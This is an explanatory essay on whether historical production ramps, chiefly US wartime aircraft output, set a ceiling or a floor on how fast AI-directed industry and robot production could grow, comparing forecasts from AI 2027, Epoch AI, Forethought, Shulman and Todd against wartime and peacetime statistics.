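# Do historical production ramps limit or understate how fast AI-directed industry could grow?

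## What does it mean to call a historical ramp a ceiling or a floor?

In early 1942, five General Motors car plants in New Jersey, Maryland and New York became the company's Eastern Aircraft Division. The US Navy wanted more Wildcat and Avenger carrier aircraft than Grumman could build alone, and General Motors needed work for plants that were about to lose the civilian car market. According to General Aviation News (2020), the first visits by General Motors managers and engineers to Grumman showed that the two companies made things very differently. Other car makers converted in similar ways, and for a time American output of several weapons more than doubled every year.

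People who forecast the effects of advanced AI often look back to these years to estimate how fast factories, machines and robots could multiply if AI planned and managed the work. They draw opposite lessons. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) convert existing factories to robot production much as the United States converted its car plants, only faster. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if the bureaucrats of the 1940s could do it in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one, though he adds that he is sceptical himself. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects much slower growth. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, he allows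 10 to 20 years between the first fully capable humanoid robot and 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

### Measuring a ramp

A production ramp is a rapid, sustained rise in the output of a good or an industry. Its speed has two common measures. The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so a multiplier of 2.0 means that output doubled. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at a constant rate, and it follows from the multiplier:

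doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln (annual multiplier)

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an annual production multiplier of 2.8 for American fighter planes in the Second World War. At that rate, production doubles every 0.67 years (ln 2 / ln 2.8 = 0.693 / 1.030), or about 8 months. Before the mobilisation the multiplier was 1.25, so doubling took a little over three years.

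Duration matters as much as speed. If output grows 2.8-fold each year, it reaches 2.8 times its starting level after one year and 22 times after three. An industry could therefore beat the wartime rate for six months and still fall well short of the total wartime increase, so a claim that AI would "match" the war is incomplete without a duration.

### AI-directed production

AI-directed production is production that AI plans and manages, while people, robots or both do the physical work. The research organisation Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before it directs robots, because better planning requires no new factory machinery. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes an AI that advises workers through wearable cameras and microphones and coordinates many people across complicated projects. In AI 2027, workers receive instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality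 glasses. Even Lee grants that a society could in theory run this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people would refuse.

Forethought puts the gain in physical output from this arrangement at about tenfold. Roughly a factor of 2 comes from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, a factor of 3 from better-run firms, and another factor of 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. These are loose guesses, based partly on the spread of productivity between workers and between firms, and multiplying them together assumes that machines, materials and power keep pace with the labour. More importantly, the gain happens only once. If it took three years to arrive, output would multiply by about 2.15 each year, which would closely resemble a wartime ramp. Output would then level off, because the number of people and how efficiently each can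 work are both limited.

A factory that makes machine tools today can equip another factory, but it can't make the workers to staff it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks this has always been the critical constraint on physical production. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) examines what happens when artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, removes this constraint. Factories could then make robots to staff new factories. Suppose that a group of automated plants, together with the mines and power stations that supply it, can build a complete copy of itself in a year, including the robots. There would be two such groups after one year, four after two years and 1,024 after ten, without any new human workers. No single robot would need to be able to copy itself, as long as the machines across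 all the factories could together make every kind of machine required.

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth of physical output once automated factories can build more automated factories. If they copy themselves at a constant rate, output doubles at regular intervals. Those intervals shorten if robots become easier to make as their numbers grow, since robots that are twice as easy to make multiply twice as fast. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doublings would each take on the order of a year. If robots cannot do some necessary job, the supply of human workers again limits growth.

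### Ceiling, floor or neither

Calling historical ramps a ceiling means claiming that AI-directed industry is unlikely to grow faster than the fastest of them. The best argument for this is that those ramps already had nearly everything that money and authority can provide. Ford built the Willow Run bomber factory at the government's request, and three years after that request it was producing a bomber an hour. Astral Codex Ten attributes its speed to near-unlimited money, near-unlimited government support, talented managers and Ford's existing capacity to build and staff factories. On this view, the physical work of putting up buildings, installing machines and supplying them with materials still limited output, and better thinking does little to speed up that work. Denain and Rivière estimate that new factories still take six to nine months to build in China at the very fastest, and two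 years or more in most Western countries.

The floor claim is that AI-directed industry would grow at least as fast as historical ramps, and probably faster. People managed the wartime ramps with paper records, human planners and a workforce that they had to recruit and train as they went. An AI-directed industry could use the same methods and would also have better ones. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's *Once robots can do physical jobs* (2025), a short estimate of how quickly robot production could expand, makes the floor claim for the case where superintelligence is involved at every level of the process. In that case, the commenter says, estimates that take human feats such as the wartime scale-up and adjust them somewhat upwards "should be the lower bound".

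Treating wartime ramps as a floor on how fast AI-directed industry could grow assumes that it would have every advantage that made those ramps fast, plus others. If it lacks one of those wartime advantages, the inference fails, however good the planning. Treating the ramps as a ceiling assumes either that they ran close to a physical limit or that AI-directed industry would have only some of the wartime advantages and no new ones.

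A third position is that if the AI case adds some advantages and removes others, and nobody knows how large they are, then the wartime rate is neither a ceiling nor a floor. Denain and Rivière come close to this. They treat the wartime ramps as a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one, and conclude that it is "unclear whether these cases are optimistic or pessimistic" for robots. They note that demand for capable robots could be far larger than any wartime order, but that wartime governments could redirect whole industries. They assume throughout that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, so someone could share their doubt and still think the wartime rate is a floor for an expansion run by a superintelligence.

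Binder reaches a similar position without relying on historical precedents. He calculates a growth rate from what each industry buys and what equipment it uses. His more technical paper, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), presents the result as a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects technology to improve as well. This is also a floor, but it rests on production data, so its validity doesn't depend on what happened in the war.

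### One product, one industry, a whole economy

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing rates that describe different things. A rate may describe one product such as fighter planes, an industry such as aircraft or electricity, or everything a country makes.

Output of one product can grow much faster than the economy as a whole, but not for long. Suppose an economy has an annual output of 100, of which one product accounts for 1, and output of that product multiplies by 2.8 each year for three years, reaching 22. If everything else stays at 99, total output is now 121, and the economy has grown by under 7 per cent a year, a doubling time of about 11 years. If instead the extra 21 came entirely from plants and workers that used to make other things, total output is still 100. After five years at that pace, the product alone would come to 172, more than the whole economy made at the start,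 so by then either the economy has begun to grow very fast or the ramp has ended.

An industry's measured growth rate depends on which products are counted. Aircraft output at the five General Motors plants rose from nothing, but their total output, cars included, may have changed far less. Robots today are a clearer example. Denain and Rivière find that production of humanoid robots has been doubling every 6 months and production of robotic arms about every 8 years. But the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, against 570,000 arms. If both rates held for another year, combined production of the two, in units, would grow by about 17 per cent. Humanoid production has grown so fast largely because it started from a very small quantity, which is known as a base effect.

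Base effects can even make it hard to tell which side a forecaster is on. Lee's forecast of 10 to 20 years implies a long wait but also fast growth. Going from a single prototype to 100 million robots takes nearly 27 doublings, and reaching a billion takes 30. Fitting those into 10 to 20 years means doubling every four to nine months throughout, a pace comparable to that of wartime fighter production or faster. A sceptic about AI-run industry can therefore predict a multiplier that the ceiling claim would rule out if it were read literally and applied to a single product.

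The same gap between levels appears in Binder's model of future growth. He uses US government tables of what industries buy from one another to model what would follow if artificial general intelligence arrived today. He calculates that a fully automated economy would double its output roughly every year. But the existing economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools to make more, so its overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, would take about four years. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. If Binder is right, the floor claim would hold for robots during those years but fail for electricity.

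| What the rate describes | Doubling time | Annual multiplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 4.0 | Denain and Rivière |
| US fighter planes, wartime | 8 months | 2.8 | Denain and Rivière |
| Electricity generation, first doubling after general AI (model) | about 4 years | 1.19 | Binder |
| Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | about 8 years | 1.09 | Denain and Rivière |
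| Economies of the fastest-developing countries | under 10 years | above 1.07 | AI 2027 |
| The modern human economy | about 20 years | 1.035 | AI 2027 |

Writers on the subject sometimes mix different levels of growth, such as a single plant's output and the growth of the whole economy. As one reference point, AI 2027 says that a car plant takes under a year to produce about its own weight in cars, and compares this with the twenty years that the human economy takes to double. The comparison is suggestive, but the plant does not make the presses, buildings, steel and electricity it would need to copy itself. Other industries make those at their own speeds.

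### The differences that decide the matter

Two differences between the wartime economies and an AI-directed one point towards faster growth:

- Planning and engineering would be abundant. Wartime firms had a limited number of people who could lay out a factory or redraw a design, whereas a capable AI can run in many copies at once.
- Labour could become a manufactured good. This applies only once robots do the physical work. While AI directs human workers, the case for beating the wartime rates has to rest on better planning and management.

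Three point the other way:

- Urgency may be weaker. The countries in the war believed they were fighting for survival, and high profits or rivalry between states may not push as hard. Todd, in his reply under *Once robots can do physical jobs*, thought that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war.
- Governments may coerce less. Wartime states could stop the production of civilian cars and direct materials to the factories they favoured.
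- Many of the precedents copied known designs. General Motors did not have to invent the Wildcat, because Grumman already had, and countries that industrialised quickly could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. Economists call that catch-up growth, as opposed to frontier growth, the growth of an economy or industry that already uses the best known methods.

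## How fast were the fastest ramps, and how should they be measured?

American military aircraft production is the best-documented wartime ramp. Modley (1945) collected the official figures in *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945*, a handbook for the manufacturers' trade association. American factories produced 2,141 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,369 in 1944, a 45-fold increase. At a constant growth rate, annual output would have multiplied by 2.14 each year, doubling every 11 months.

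Growth was far from constant, and the wider economy grew much more slowly than aircraft production. *Industrial Materials Output and Total Industrial Production in Peace and War* (Moore, 1944), a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production up to July 1943. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* covers all six years.

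| Year | Military aircraft | Multiplier | Airframe weight with spares (million lb) | Multiplier | Industrial production, multiplier | Real GDP, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | series begins in 1940 | | | |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.84 | 24.6 | | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| 1941 | 19,290 | 3.17 | 85.7 | 3.48 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 1942 | 47,873 | 2.48 | 292.6 | 3.41 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 1943 | 85,946 | 1.80 | 742.9 | 2.54 | 1.13 (to July) | 1.17 |
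| 1944 | 96,369 | 1.12 | 1,110.7 | 1.50 | | 1.08 |

The aircraft multiplier peaked at 3.17 in 1941 and fell every year after that. But the largest absolute increase came in 1943, when factories made 38,000 more aircraft than the year before, compared with an increase of 13,000 in 1941. As the base grew, each extra thousand aircraft was a smaller percentage increase.

The multiplier of 1.12 for 1944 is weak evidence that the factories had reached a physical limit, because the services were getting the aircraft they needed. Monthly output peaked at 9,117 aircraft in March 1944 and had fallen to 6,697 by December. But *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that manufacturers were meeting their schedules with 14 per cent fewer workers than at the peak. Plants were dismissing unsatisfactory workers, and layoffs had begun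 to rise.

### Units and weight

Counting aircraft treats a two-seat trainer and a four-engined bomber as equal. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of Army Air Forces statistical tables, trainers fell from 48 per cent of the aircraft the services accepted in 1941 to 8 per cent in 1944. Over the same years, acceptances of heavy bombers rose from 318 to 15,173. The historian Irving Holley, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft production during WWII* (2020), points out that the large aircraft needed up to four times as many engines and propellers as fighters.

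Levenson therefore preferred airframe weight. Output by weight rose 45-fold in the four years from 1940, while the number of aircraft rose 16-fold, because the average aircraft, with its spares, became nearly three times as heavy. The average annual multiplier was 2.6 in weight and 2.0 in units. The two measures differ most in relative terms in 1944, when the plants made only slightly more aircraft than in 1943 but much bigger ones.

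Weight is also an imperfect measure. A pound of bomber does not take the same work as a pound of trainer, and airframe weight excludes the engines. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, puts the rise in total engine horsepower between 1940 and 1944 at 27-fold, well below the rise in airframe weight. Some aircraft in these totals also left the factory before they were ready for combat. To keep the assembly lines moving, the Army sent new aircraft to separate modification centres, which added guns, armour and radios or corrected defects. Production counts rose faster partly because the Army had moved this work out of the factories. At their peak, the centres employed more than 45,000 people.

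### What a bomber was worth

Another way to combine trainers and bombers is to add up their value. The War Production Board priced each year's output at the unit costs of August 1943, so that changes in cost would not affect the total. By this measure, the output of airframes, engines, propellers and spare parts rose almost tenfold between 1941 and 1944, while the number of aircraft rose fivefold and airframe weight rose 13-fold. Growth in value falls between the other two partly because spending on engines grew more slowly than spending on airframes. So for the aircraft industry as a whole, unit counts probably understate growth and weight probably overstates it.

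Holding prices fixed matters when measuring a ramp. *The Production Record* says that the value of aircraft output rose 30-fold between 1940 and 1944. Its 1940 figure matches one that Modley gives at 1940 costs, but its 1944 figure uses August 1943 costs, so the 30-fold rise mixes growth in output with changes in price.

Sales figures can also count the same work twice. If a car company sells a wing for $30,000 and the aircraft maker sells the finished aircraft for $100,000, their combined sales are $130,000, but only $100,000 worth of aircraft exists. Economists avoid this by using value added, the value of output minus purchased inputs. In 1939 the aircraft industry produced output worth $279 million and spent $96 million on materials, energy and contract work, so its value added was $183 million. The distinction became more important during the war as subcontractors' share of airframe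 weight rose to about 30 per cent. It also matters for robots, because a company that assembles them from purchased motors and gearboxes can multiply its own output quickly for as long as its suppliers have spare capacity.

### How much did total output grow?

The Federal Reserve's index rose by 90 per cent between 1939 and July 1943. Real GDP rose by 92 per cent between 1939 and 1944, or 14 per cent a year, a doubling time of a little over five years. Aircraft output had grown 40-fold by 1943. It could grow so much faster than the other two measures because the industry started so small, with sales in 1939 equivalent to about 0.3 per cent of GDP.

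The figures for total output are much less reliable than the aircraft counts, however. Moore built a separate index from the output of industrial materials such as metals, fuels and textiles. It had risen by only 35 per cent by 1942, when the Federal Reserve's index was up 68 per cent. Most of the gap came from industries that had converted to war production. When a car plant switches to tanks, there is no continuous output series to follow, so the Federal Reserve estimated the output of machinery and transport equipment by multiplying hours worked by an assumed output per hour that rose steadily. These two groups accounted for 18 of the 24 points that the Federal Reserve's index gained in 1942.

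Moore showed how much depends on that assumption. Employment in 35 metalworking industries rose by 85 per cent between June 1940 and April 1943, and by then more than half of the workers were in converted plants. Assuming that output per worker in unconverted plants rose by 20 per cent, total output rose by 96 per cent if workers in converted plants were four-fifths as productive as those in unconverted plants, by 122 per cent if they were equally productive, and by 154 per cent if they were a quarter more productive. Moore thought a case could be made for any of these. He concluded that, for the switch from peace to war, it was "best to abandon any attempt to measure total industrial production".

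Another problem with GDP is that it uses prices to add together goods and services as different as bombers, bread and haircuts. In peacetime, prices partly reflect what buyers are willing to give up. During the war, the government was the only buyer of bombers and negotiated what it paid for them. It also controlled the prices of most civilian goods and rationed many of them. The economic historian Robert Higgs centred his 1992 article *Wartime Prosperity?* on this problem, arguing that prices in a command economy do not measure value, so a total that adds munitions to consumer goods has no clear meaning.

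Price controls also distort the correction for inflation. If total spending rises by 50 per cent while true prices rise by 25 per cent, real output has grown by 20 per cent (1.5 ÷ 1.25). But if controls hold the official price index to a 10 per cent rise, because it misses black markets and falling quality, statisticians will record growth of 36 per cent (1.5 ÷ 1.1). Moore similarly wrote in 1944 that it was seriously doubtful whether the Commerce Department's wartime estimates were comparable with its peacetime ones.

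Higgs mainly criticised the belief that the war made Americans prosperous. That criticism is strong, since the national accounts show real consumer spending rising by only about 16 per cent between 1939 and 1944, while real government purchases rose more than sixfold. The criticism matters less for claims about what factories can make, because a bomber contains the same aluminium whether or not anyone would have bought it freely. Still, wartime GDP growth of 14 per cent a year is a rough estimate, and forecasters who use it as a benchmark should allow a wide margin on either side.

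### Peacetime comparisons

Most other fast ramps were slower than wartime aircraft production, but several started from a much larger base or lasted much longer. Tooze, in *Modern growth surges*, quotes Branko Milanović's estimate that Chinese income per head grew by 8.1 per cent a year from 1978 to 2022, which amounts to about a 31-fold increase. Japan's grew by 7.1 per cent a year for 39 years. The other peacetime rates below are rounded from national and industry statistics, so small differences between them mean little.

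| Case | What grew | Period | Starting size | Average annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | Airframe weight | 1940–44 | 24.6 million lb | 2.6 | 9 months |
| Chinese electric vehicles, including plug-in hybrids | Vehicles made | 2020–24 | 1.4 million | 1.75 | 15 months |
| Chinese solar panels | Capacity of panels made | 2020–24 | 125 gigawatts | 1.5 | 21 months |
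| Chinese steel | Tonnes made | 2000–10 | 130 million tonnes | 1.17 | 4 years |
| US economy | Real GDP | 1939–44 | 131 million people | 1.14 | 5 years |
| Soviet steel | Tonnes made | 1928–40 | 4.3 million tonnes | 1.13 | 6 years |
| Japan | Real GDP | 1960–70 | 93 million people | 1.10 | 7 years |
| South Korea | Real GDP | 1980–90 | 38 million people | 1.10 | 7 years |
| China | Real income per head | 1978–2022 | 960 million people | 1.08 | 9 years |

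Steel output serves as a proxy for Soviet industry because the official Soviet index of industrial output is unreliable. The index valued new kinds of machinery at the prices of 1926–27, when those machines were scarce and expensive, and this inflated its growth. Measuring steel in tonnes avoids that problem but covers only one product.

The single products at the top of the table doubled in months, while the national economies took years, even those catching up with richer ones. Chinese steel, a middle case, was already a very large industry in 2000 and still grew almost fivefold in ten years.

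### What inflates a historical rate

Base effects are the most common cause. Acceptances of heavy bombers multiplied by 8.2 in 1942, from a base of 318, but by only 1.6 in 1944. American aircraft production grew even faster in the First World War, when deliveries and exports rose from 2,148 in fiscal 1917 to 14,020 in fiscal 1918, a multiplier of 6.5. The Second World War never matched that rate, yet its factories could turn out 14,000 aircraft in about eight weeks of 1944. (Modley warns that the figures from before 1925 are good only for showing trends.)

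The base may be in dispute. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives American output in 1939 as 921 warplanes, less than half of Modley's total. With that base and the same 1944 output, the wartime increase is 105-fold instead of 45-fold, and the average annual multiplier is 2.5 instead of 2.1.

A small starting base stops helping a product grow quickly once the product uses a large share of something scarce. In the second quarter of 1944, aircraft production used only 0.2 per cent of the country's carbon steel but half of its aluminium. Doubling aircraft output again would have taken almost all of the aluminium, unless smelters expanded as well. The size of the economy also limited growth. Aircraft output in 1944 was equivalent to nearly 8 per cent of GDP, so another 45-fold increase would have required more than three times the country's entire output. For robots, it is therefore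 useful to estimate what share of the supply of motors, gearboxes or copper they would use after each doubling.

Quoting the best year also exaggerates a ramp's speed. If aircraft output had kept growing at its 1941 rate for three more years, American factories would have made about 614,000 aircraft in 1944, more than six times the number they actually made. At a bomber an hour, day and night, Ford's Willow Run plant would have made 8,760 a year, but the Army accepted 3,991 from it in 1944, its best year. Even the multiplier of 2.8 that Denain and Rivière use for fighters looks high for a sustained rate. In the Army Air Forces' tables, fighter acceptances grew by a factor of 2.6 in 1941 and by less in each later year, so 2.8 must reflect earlier growth or a different count.

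Converting existing plants can look like adding new capacity. In Moore's metalworking figures, for every 100 workers in June 1940 there were 185 in April 1943. Of those 185, about 107 worked in converted plants and 78 in plants that still made their main peacetime product. Output of the new products could therefore rise from almost nothing while the workforce less than doubled. An industry can convert its existing plants only once, so after AI-directed managers had converted every suitable car plant to robot production, further growth would depend on building new plants.

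Aircraft production relied less on conversion than this might suggest. The gross value of the industry's own buildings and equipment rose 34-fold, from $114 million in 1939 to about $3.9 billion at the end of 1944. That investment took time to raise output. Spending on new aircraft plants and equipment peaked in the third quarter of 1942, about a year and a half before monthly aircraft production.

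### Ramps that disappointed

Writers who want to show what industry can do tend to choose Willow Run or the fighter programme, which biases the sample towards success. The Army Air Forces' plant-by-plant records contain many less impressive cases. General Motors' Fisher Body division delivered 14 P-75 fighters in Cleveland, and a Higgins plant in New Orleans delivered two transport aircraft. Three factories in different states together completed 174 AT-21 trainers. North American Aviation's Dallas plant made 18,784 aircraft. The records do not separate plants that failed to build an aircraft from plants whose orders the Army cancelled because it no longer wanted the aircraft, so the number of true failures is unknown.

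Willow Run started slowly. It delivered 24 bombers in 1942 and, according to *The Production Record*, reached production later than most other airframe plants despite Ford's resources. Car-making methods were hard to adapt to airframes, and Ford needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had planned for. Measuring the ramp only by the plant's 1944 output leaves out this early delay, which would worry an investor or a general.

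National totals correct for some of this, because they include the plants that underperformed, but they don't correct for the choice of product. By the Federal Reserve's estimates, production of transport equipment rose by 78 per cent in 1942, machinery by 39 per cent, chemicals by 24 per cent, and iron and steel by 7 per cent, while lumber, furniture, shoes and printing all fell. Some of those falls were deliberate, since the government wanted the materials and workers for weapons, but they still belong in any account of how fast American industry grew.

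More recent demand shocks have also produced slower ramps. In Denain and Rivière's data, the multipliers are 1.7 for American and European artillery shells and 1.3 for small attack drones. Including such cases lowers the typical rate but does not change the fastest rates, so it matters more for predicting a likely speed than for estimating what is possible.

### Choosing a measure

A historical growth rate is a fair comparison for a claim about AI-directed industry if it measures the same kind of thing, was sustained for as long, and began from a similar share of the economy and of the key materials. For forecasts of robot numbers, the best comparison is the aircraft series. Counting units is adequate if the robots stay much the same, but weight or value at fixed costs is a better measure if they become larger or more complex. On those measures, wartime aircraft production grew by a factor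 of about 2.0 to 2.6 a year for four years. If the claim covers robot makers together with their suppliers, value added at fixed prices is the right measure because it counts each stage of the work once.

Claims about total economic growth should be compared with GDP growth, which was roughly 14 per cent a year during the war. Claims about an industrial explosion should be compared with growth in capital goods, the machines, buildings and equipment that make other things. Modley's figures imply that the gross value of all American manufacturing facilities rose by 61 per cent from July 1940 to December 1944, or about 11 per cent a year. That is far slower than the growth in aircraft, but it isn't an upper limit, because the United States was putting much of its industrial output into weapons, which cannot build factories. An economy that reinvested that output could have expanded its factories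 faster.

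## How have forecasts of AI takeoff used these precedents?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy, was among the first to base a forecast on wartime conversion. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel asked him how AI systems that had far surpassed human researchers would change the physical world. Shulman compared robot makers, which built a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year and took in tens of billions of dollars, with car makers, which built more than 60 million cars and took in over $2 trillion. He argued that an AI-run economy would therefore convert car plants to make robots. American industry had made a similar switch over several years during the Second World War, and Shulman stressed that it did so without superhuman management at any step.

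In this argument, the war sets a lower bound only on the speed of conversion. If ordinary managers could convert an industry in a few years, much better ones should be able to do it at least as quickly. Shulman did not estimate how much quicker, but he did estimate that the converted plants could make about a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same weight of machinery as before.

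Shulman based his growth rate for the period after the conversion on how soon a robot would pay for itself, rather than on history. A good industrial robot cost about $50,000, and one that worked around the clock under expert AI direction might do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so it would pay for itself in months. But an industry that doubles every year can't spread the cost of a factory over ten years, and he thought this could raise capital costs about tenfold. He expected mass production, better technology and the end of payments for human expertise to lower costs by a similar factor. He concluded that the number of robots would double in less than a year, and later in a matter of months.

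That conclusion depends on two rough tenfold guesses cancelling out. If they cancel exactly, a robot that does $300,000 of work a year pays back its $50,000 cost in two months. If the savings are only threefold, the effective cost is about $167,000 and payback takes nearly seven months. With no savings, it takes 20 months. Payback time is also a financial measure, and Shulman warned that it would diverge from the time machines need to build copies of themselves.

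Shulman returned to the subject in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. According to the programme's introduction, a machine economy that doubles every few months "could be a conservative estimate", because some complex organisms can copy themselves in days. Shulman also replied to people who doubt that construction could speed up a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He said it already has since the time when about ten million people owned little more than stone hand axes, and that a larger population of builders naturally builds more. He thinks rich countries build slowly partly because they restrict building, and that China and Dubai show what happens when governments allow it. The stone-age comparison supports the size of the increase he has in mind but not its speed, since the historical increase took many thousands of years.

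### A billion robots from car plants

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd made the conversion argument more precise. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If half of the car industry's capacity survives the conversion, the plants could make about 840 million robots a year (135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80), which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years.

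Todd uses the weights to estimate how many robots the converted plants could make. He bases the conversion time on the wartime car makers, which switched to aircraft and tanks in "a matter of years". His main estimate starts from that precedent and includes no adjustment for AI. He then guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history.

Comparing cars with robots by weight is risky because a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram. A commenter on Todd's essay argued that surgical robots and chip-making equipment are better comparisons, that people still build such machines largely by hand, and that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Todd partly allows for this by doubling his estimate of a robot's eventual cost.

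Prices give another check on the estimate. Todd says that humanoids cost about $100,000 each when makers produce 10,000 a year, and he assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. Going from 10,000 to a billion takes 16.6 doublings, which would cut the cost to about $2,500. A billion robots would then cost $2.5 trillion, not far above the car industry's present revenue. But Todd notes that estimates of the reduction per doubling in other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. At 10 per cent, each robot would still cost about $17,000 and a billion would cost $17 trillion, far more than converted car plants could plausibly produce. The estimate therefore depends on robots becoming almost as cheap per kilogram as cars.

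Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion within five years also means growing more than tenfold every year. American aircraft production never came close to that. But Todd's scenario would move a smaller share of the economy into one product than the United States did over five years of wartime expansion. Shulman puts the car industry at 2 or 3 per cent of the economy, while American aircraft production went from about 0.3 per cent of GDP in 1939 to nearly 8 per cent in 1944. Todd's growth rate is so high mainly because robot production starts from almost nothing. Wartime history gives reasonable support for moving that much industry in five years, but much less for the assumption that converted car plants could produce half the weight in robots that they used to produce in cars.

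If car plants prove unsuitable, Todd's figures give much slower growth. His lower bound is 30 per cent a year, which many large companies have sustained. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 44 years. Tesla more than doubled its car production in many individual years, but even if robot production doubled every year, the same increase would take 17 years.

### Did wartime output grow tenfold a year?

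A commenter on Todd's estimate, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed using the wartime growth rate directly. The commenter first imagined a world without advanced AI in which everyone believed humanoid robots were the key to winning a war. From a quick look at the data, the commenter thought combat aircraft production had risen tenfold in one or two years early in the war, then slowed to about a doubling each year. Robot production might therefore grow tenfold a year "for a couple years", going from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. The commenter guessed that the same increase would take about one year if superintelligence directed everything and governments waived regulations.

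The wartime rate is the starting point for the human-only case. A later comment in the exchange, which makes the floor claim, suggests adjusting for superintelligence by a factor of about five. On this view, the fastest outcome depends on the laws of physics and biology.

The commenter's description of the early war years is roughly right, but it does not support the five-year projection. American output of military aircraft rose ninefold in the two years from 1939 to 1941, then fivefold in the next three years. Tenfold growth every year would have taken it from 2,141 aircraft in 1939 to 214 million in 1944. If output rose tenfold in two years and then doubled annually, as the commenter described, reaching a billion robots a year would take about 15 years. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot, and that wartime producers "didn't quite achieve that".

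The table below shows how long robot production would take to go from 10,000 a year to a billion at several growth rates. It assumes each rate holds throughout, which is optimistic for the historical cases because none of them kept up its growth long enough to increase output 100,000-fold.

| Rate | Annual multiplier | Years to a billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies, sustained (Todd) | 1.3 | 44 |
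| Doubling every year | 2.0 | 17 |
| US military aircraft, 1939–44 average | 2.14 | 15 |
| US fighters, wartime (Denain and Rivière) | 2.8 | 11 |
| US synthetic rubber, wartime (Denain and Rivière) | 4.65 | 7.5 |
| The commenter's assumption | 10 | 5 |

Replacing the tenfold assumption with the average aircraft rate, while keeping the fivefold speed-up, changes the forecast from one year to three. That would still be faster than any ramp in the historical record, so the error matters much less than the factor of five, for which the commenter gave no calculation. Todd replied that it sounded plausible.

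A speed-up factor can also apply either to the schedule or to the annual growth multiplier. The commenter's fivefold speed-up shortens the whole schedule, so five years of growth happen in one. The aircraft record's annual multiplier of 2.14 would then be raised to the fifth power, giving about 45. If AI instead made each year's multiplier five times larger, it would be only 10.7, and reaching a billion robots a year would take nearly five years instead of three.

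### "Except faster"

Kokotajlo later wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In its scenario, the United States and China in 2028 set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and most regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. The zones make some consumer goods and weapons, but they use most of their new capacity to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month.

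A short note explaining the scenario's reasoning describes something similar to the wartime conversion, "except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". Existing factories would make robots that were better and cheaper than today's. Those robots would help build more efficient factories, which would make more advanced robots, until the robot economy was as large as the human one. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a later account of his views, Kokotajlo again compares the conversion of car factories to wartime production and expects superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months.

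Here the authors use the war as a starting point that they expect AI to beat, though their note doesn't estimate by how much. They don't base their estimate of later growth on the war. They estimate that a fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, and that trade with the rest of the world would make it grow faster still. Besides the car plant that makes its own weight in cars, they cite plants and insects, many of which can double their numbers in weeks, and bacteria, which can do so in hours. These organisms show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence about factories, because an insect gets its materials from food that is already there, while a factory depends on mines, smelters and power stations.

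The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that on current trends the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds (four-legged robots) a year by the end of 2027. Robotic arms would add nearly 700,000 at their present growth rate. Production would have to grow about ninefold in 2028 if the scenario counts all three kinds, or 60-fold if it counts only humanoids. American heavy bomber production grew less than ninefold in 1942, and it started from a far smaller base.

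### Willow Run in one year instead of three

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the scenario's speed by asking whether a superintelligence would have the same four advantages as Ford's Willow Run bomber plant: money, government support, talent and factories. He thinks investors would supply the money, and he expects governments to help for fear of falling behind. If full automation gave a country growth of 50 per cent a year and half-hearted automation gave 25 per cent, he argues, a delay of more than a year or so would amount to slow national suicide. He thinks talent would not be a problem for a superintelligence. As for factories, he notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies except Tesla combined, so it could buy Ford.

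If Alexander is right on all four points, AI-directed industry would have what Willow Run had, which is a reason to expect it to match Willow Run's three years. Only his claim about talent might justify shortening that to one year. Alexander himself doubts the shorter time, but says he can object only with "vague heuristics", while Kokotajlo and the other forecasters have researched the question.

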